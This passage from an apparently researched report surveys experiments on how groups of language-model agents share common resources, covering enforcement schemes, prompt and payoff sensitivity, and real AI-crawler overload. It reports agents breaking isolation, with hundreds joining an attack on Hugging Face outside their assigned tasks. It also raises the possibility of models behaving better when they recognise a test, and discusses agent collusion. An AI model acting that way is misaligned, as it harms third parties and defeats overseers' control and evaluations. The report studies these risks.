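| One common contract or mediator | Every agent accepts or delegates | 500 decisions |
| A cap enforced by software | Check each catch once | 500 checks |
| Random inspections and large fines | Inspect 3.3 percent of agents | 17 inspections |

Peer punishment quickly becomes burdensome, and checking for defectors is only part of the burden. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake et al., 2025) studied eight agents that split restaurant bills and could punish anyone who ordered the expensive meal. Punishing also left the punisher worse off, so each agent had an incentive to leave it to the others. Some agents therefore also punished those who had failed to punish. In a group of 500 with one defector, each of the other 499 agents would have to check whether the other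 498 had punished the defector, which adds almost another 250,000 checks.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues concluded that punishment promotes cooperation, but they assigned the agents' strategies themselves. Agents with three of the four strategies always cooperate, and those with the fourth defect only until someone punishes them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents that keep defecting because they benefit from it. In Piedrahita and colleagues' sanctioning game, punishment by some reasoning models wiped out much of the gain from cooperation.

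A common contract or mediator needs few decisions, but it becomes fragile if every agent has to take part. If each agent independently accepts with a probability of 99 percent, all agents accept 95 percent of the time in a group of five, but less than 1 percent of the time in a group of 500. A mediator could tolerate some refusals and keep cooperating on behalf of the agents that accept, but then an agent gains by refusing. The operator of a service can avoid this problem by making acceptance a condition of access.

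Software caps and random inspections remain practical in larger groups, since the work grows only in proportion to the group and no agent has to keep track of the others. In GovSim, the software could reset each agent's cap every month to half the stock divided by the number of agents, which would also avoid the outdated limits that agents failed to renegotiate. Fines need fewer checks than caps, but an agent that expects to be caught could leave before it pays, unless it had to put down a deposit on entry. With a deposit of $120,000, the earlier calculation applies, and 17 inspections a month are enough for 500 agents.

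The cap and the deposit both depend on knowing which user controls each agent. If the cap applies per agent, a user who registers ten agents gets ten shares of the lake, and the other users' shares shrink. A deposit makes this more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because an agent that looks honest gets its deposit back. The cap therefore has to apply to each user, and the operator has to verify which agents belong to the same user.

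## How far results from these games apply to deployed agents

Operators have no experiment that shows how 500 highly capable agents would treat a shared service. Researchers have tested large groups and the strongest models of their time, but only separately. The table shows what the main studies covered. For studies that used many models, the table lists some of the most capable.

| Study | Agents per group | Models | Communication | Length | Stated goal |
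|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | 5 | GPT-4o, Claude-3 Opus (2024) | Group chat | 12 months, end not announced | Own long-run income |
| *Corrupted by Reasoning* | 7 | o1-preview, o3-mini (2024–25) | None | 15 rounds | None |
| Yadav and colleagues | 10 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Messages | 20 rounds | Revenue of the whole system |
| Tewolde and colleagues | 2–3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 (2025) | Votes on contracts and mediators | 1 round, or 5 on average | Own points |
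| Rehm | 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini (2025–26) | Chat, and laws in some versions | 12 rounds | Catch enough to survive |
| *Draining the Energy Commons* | 4 | GPT-5.4 Mini, Grok 4.3 (2026) | None | At least 12 rounds | Own electricity supply |
| Huynh and colleagues | 6 | GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (2026) | None | 10 rounds | None in the basic version |
| Yuan and colleagues | 5–100 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (2026) | None | 12 months or more | Varied between prompts |
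| Willis and colleagues | 4–256 | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini (2025–26) | None | 20 rounds | Selfish or collective |

Only Yuan and colleagues and Willis and colleagues studied groups of more than ten agents. Yuan and colleagues switched extended reasoning off, and Willis and colleagues, who needed 9,216 strategies, chose low reasoning effort to control costs. The agents could not talk to each other in either study. It is therefore unknown how a hundred agents would behave if they could both reason at length and talk to each other. Affonso's study included stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6, and one of its 38 games had a shared stock of 100 units, but it measured how individual models play, not how a large population behaves.

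This gap may matter less than it seems, because people who deploy many agents may well choose cheap models. Huynh and colleagues picked their five models for that reason.

The games are also short. Suppose a group has a 1 percent chance each month of making a mistake that ruins the resource. It would preserve the resource through a twelve-month game 89 percent of the time and have a better than even chance of doing so in five games in a row. Over ten years, it would preserve the resource only 30 percent of the time.

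### The same game in different words

Curvo and colleagues rewrote GovSim's fishery as a shared house in which rubbish accumulates. Removing it takes time and money, and the house becomes unlivable if the agents remove too little. The mathematics is the same as in the fishery, but the results were very different.

| Model | Months the lake lasted | Months the house lasted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 |
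| Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Five models that had failed every run with the lake succeeded in every run with the house. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models, like people, respond more strongly to a possible loss than to a possible gain. They also noticed that agents in the house discussed taking turns, which agents at the lake never did. People often share household chores by rotation, so the models probably learned this from their training text.

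A simpler explanation may be that the weaker models tend to name large numbers, which empties a lake but keeps a house clean. If so, they understood neither situation and did well with the house only because large numbers happened to work there.

Under any of these explanations, a model's score in the fishery is a poor guide to how it would treat a resource described in different terms. An agent that sends requests to an online service, for example, reads about response times and error messages rather than fish, so it could behave better or worse than its GovSim score suggests.

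### Payoff size and language

Even the units of the payoffs can change how a model plays. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The game's story is a criminal interrogation, and each player tries to keep its total penalty low. Each gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets no penalty and the other gets 10.

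The researchers then multiplied all four penalties by the same factor, using ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, and all five models changed how often they cooperated. Scaling should make no difference to a player that cares only about its penalty, because 0 is better than 2, and 6 is better than 10, whatever factor multiplies them.

Each player's instructions also said either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The last two columns show how many percentage points more often a model cooperated under the cooperative instruction than under the selfish one. A negative number means it cooperated more when told to be selfish.

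| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation rate | Effect of the instruction, penalties up to 1 | Effect of the instruction, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40–49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91% | −44 | −30 |

The five models' cooperation rates often changed in opposite directions, so averaging them hides most of the effect. The average rate varied by only 15 percentage points across the ten factors, while Grok's varied by 64.

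Han and colleagues do not know why the instruction so often had the opposite of its intended effect. The interrogation story may be part of the reason, since a "cooperative" suspect is usually one who cooperates with the police, which in this game would mean betraying the other player. If so, the models understood the word but misunderstood whom they were supposed to cooperate with. That would still be a problem for an operator who relies on a single word to control an agent.

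The researchers ran every version in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Within each model, payoff size mattered about twice as much in some languages as in others. Faulty prompts may explain part of this difference, because the Chinese and Arabic versions listed penalties and then told the players to maximise a reward.

These games show that one set of payoffs in one language is not enough to establish how cooperative a model is. Deployed agents will face the same conflict with stakes measured in cents, milliseconds and thousands of requests. But the games had two players and no shared stock, so they don't show that GovSim's results would change if a ton of fish earned ten cents instead of $1,000.

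### Stock answers

Language models have read about many of these games and may repeat a familiar answer without working out what the situation requires. The steady contributions that Huynh and colleagues found in the collective-risk game look like such an answer, but hints in the prompt did not cause them. The original prompt names the game as a collective-risk social dilemma and hints twice at an equal split. When the researchers deleted the hints, no model contributed less, and some contributed more. Gemini still contributed exactly 2 units in each of the ten rounds, an amount it could work out from the target, and Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units.

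Huynh and colleagues hypothesize that the equal split is an obvious answer that the models work out for themselves. It works well when all the agents are copies of one model but can fail when a different model joins the group. Six Gemini agents that each contribute 20 units reach the target of 120 exactly, and all-Gemini groups never missed it. When a Qwen agent replaced one of the six, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of Claude or Grok agents contributed more than they had to, so they could still reach the target with a Qwen agent in the group.

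A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in deployment. None of the cooperation experiments described so far measured this. Huynh and colleagues tried neutral wording that left out the game's name, but that could not rule this out, because a model can recognise a game from its rules. A direct test would give models the same incentives in an obvious game and in an ordinary-looking task, then compare their choices and any mention of a test in their reasoning.

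### Agents with a job to do

*Draining the Energy Commons* uses a setup that looks more like ordinary work. Four copies of a model each manage electricity for a user who has a surplus during the day and needs power at night. An agent can store power privately, add some to a shared reserve, reduce its own use, or draw from the reserve. Its instructions are to keep its own supply running, with no mention of preserving the reserve. The agents can't talk to each other or see what the others have taken.

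The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. The researchers varied the refill rate so that the agents' demand was below, equal to, or 10 or 20 percent above the most that the reserve could replace in a round. GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could cover their demand and overdrew it when it could not. In the scarcest condition, where demand was 1.2 times the most that the reserve could replace, their early requests averaged 1.21 times that amount, so they seem to have asked for roughly what they needed and hardly cut back. By the fifth to seventh round, the reserve had fallen below half full.

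The agents' choices reduced their own later supply. The researchers calculated that selfish planners with a discount factor of 0.95 would have sustained the reserve. The models behaved more like planners that put much less weight on the future.

This result matters because it comes from 2026 models, which should have been able to avoid GovSim's early collapses. It suggests that agents make the same kind of mistake again when they have an urgent task and too few resources to complete it. However, the agents had no group chat and most of the models were cheap versions, so the experiment cannot show whether discussion or more reasoning would have saved the reserve.

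### Websites overloaded by AI crawlers

AI companies already compete for shared resources on the open web. Willis and colleagues mention that crawlers, which are programs that download pages in bulk, have taken small code-hosting sites offline while collecting training data. According to heise online's *AI crawlers can overload servers*, the network company Fastly measured one bot sending a single website 39,000 requests a minute at its peak. That bot was a fetcher, which retrieves pages while a chatbot is answering a user. One crawler reached about 1,000 requests a minute, which could already be a considerable burden for a site that has to search a database for every request.

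Museums, libraries and archives have had the same trouble. The GLAM-E Lab surveyed such institutions in April 2025 and describes reports of bots that tried to copy entire digital collections and overwhelmed the systems hosting them.

Most of these bots are not agents like those in the games. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025, while overall internet traffic grew by 19 percent, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Web Traffic, AI Bots and Open Data* (2026). Traffic from AI agents also grew fast but remained a tiny share of the total. A crawler's owner can set how many pages it takes, so no language model is needed to make that decision. The overloaded sites are therefore evidence about owners' incentives, not about how language models reason.

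Those incentives differ from GovSim's in several ways. GovSim's moderator announces each agent's catch by name. According to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, many bots change the name they give to a website and send requests from large blocks of addresses. A site's operator may therefore see that somebody is taking too much without knowing who. The anonymous games of Willis and colleagues are a better model of this situation.

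Deployed agents can also have more owners. In GovSim, one researcher configures all five agents, but many companies may each send many bots to a popular website, and no company controls how much the others take.

The harm is also harder for the bots' owners to see. In the games, agents that overfish a lake suffer for it themselves, because they catch less the next month. A company whose crawlers overload a site may notice only slow responses, and it may already have the pages it wanted. The site pays for the extra bandwidth and staff time, and Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) points out that many open-source projects have small budgets for either.

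Finally, an overloaded server can recover. An interview in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are AI Bots Knocking Digital Collections Offline* (2025) describes servers that slowed down, went offline and returned to normal once the bots had left. Recovery makes each collapse less serious, but it also gives a selfish user less reason to avoid one. Suppose GovSim's lake closed for one month after a collapse and then reopened full. If the other four agents always took 10 tons, the fifth could take 60 tons every second month, an average of 30 tons a month instead of 10. The lake would have to stay closed for more than five months before the fifth agent would catch more by taking 10 tons every month.

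Better coordination among the bots would not necessarily help the websites, because agents can cooperate at someone else's expense. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

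### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers cannot establish that a group of agents is safe by testing each agent alone. They distinguish three kinds of group failure: miscoordination, where agents share a goal but fail to act on it together; conflict, where their goals differ; and collusion, where they cooperate when they should not, for example by keeping prices high. They also warn of dangerous capabilities or goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual" (quoted in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*).

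In the fishery game, agents can cause harm together even if none of them is dangerous alone. A monthly catch of 12 tons is harmless if one agent takes it but ruins the lake if all five do. Testing one agent alone would not reveal the problem, because the harm depends on how many others make the same choice.

Developers and operators can argue that they set their agents' goals and limit how much they may take. The experiments partly support this. When Willis and colleagues gave every agent collective instructions, groups of 256 Claude or GPT agents preserved their shared resource without communicating. If developers shipped agents with such instructions by default, many of the worst results might not occur.

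Instructions don't always have the intended effect, though, and some players cooperated less when told to be cooperative. A sensible goal for each agent may also be a bad goal for the group. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers the case most favourable to the reply, in which a single organisation configures all the agents, and still concludes that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents", because errors can spread between them and coordination can fail. The energy experiment fits this description, since one team of researchers gave all four agents the reasonable goal of keeping the power on.

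Once a single organisation has tested its whole group of agents, it can correct such a problem by rewriting their instructions or capping what each agent draws. But when the agents belong to different owners, an owner that restrains its own agents mostly leaves more for other owners' agents, so the owners face the same dilemma the agents did.

Cooperation could be easier to sustain, however, because there are usually far fewer owners than agents. The discount factor needed for restraint to be worthwhile in GovSim's lake is N/(N + 1), which is 0.998 for 500 independent agents. If five companies each ran a hundred of those agents and set a common limit for them, N would be five, and 0.83 would be enough. This works only if each company manages its agents for their combined benefit. A company that sells assistants may instead let each customer's agent pursue that customer's interest, which would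 bring the number of players back close to the number of agents.

Willis and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to favour good outcomes for the group or write concern for the group into the standard instructions, but they tested neither remedy in their simulations. Both would have to survive competition, because users in those simulations switched to selfish agents when those earned more. A limit enforced by software doesn't depend on how a model interprets its instructions or on which model a user prefers. An online service that requires an account can impose such a limit, but an open website can't do so reliably while bots can hide who owns them.
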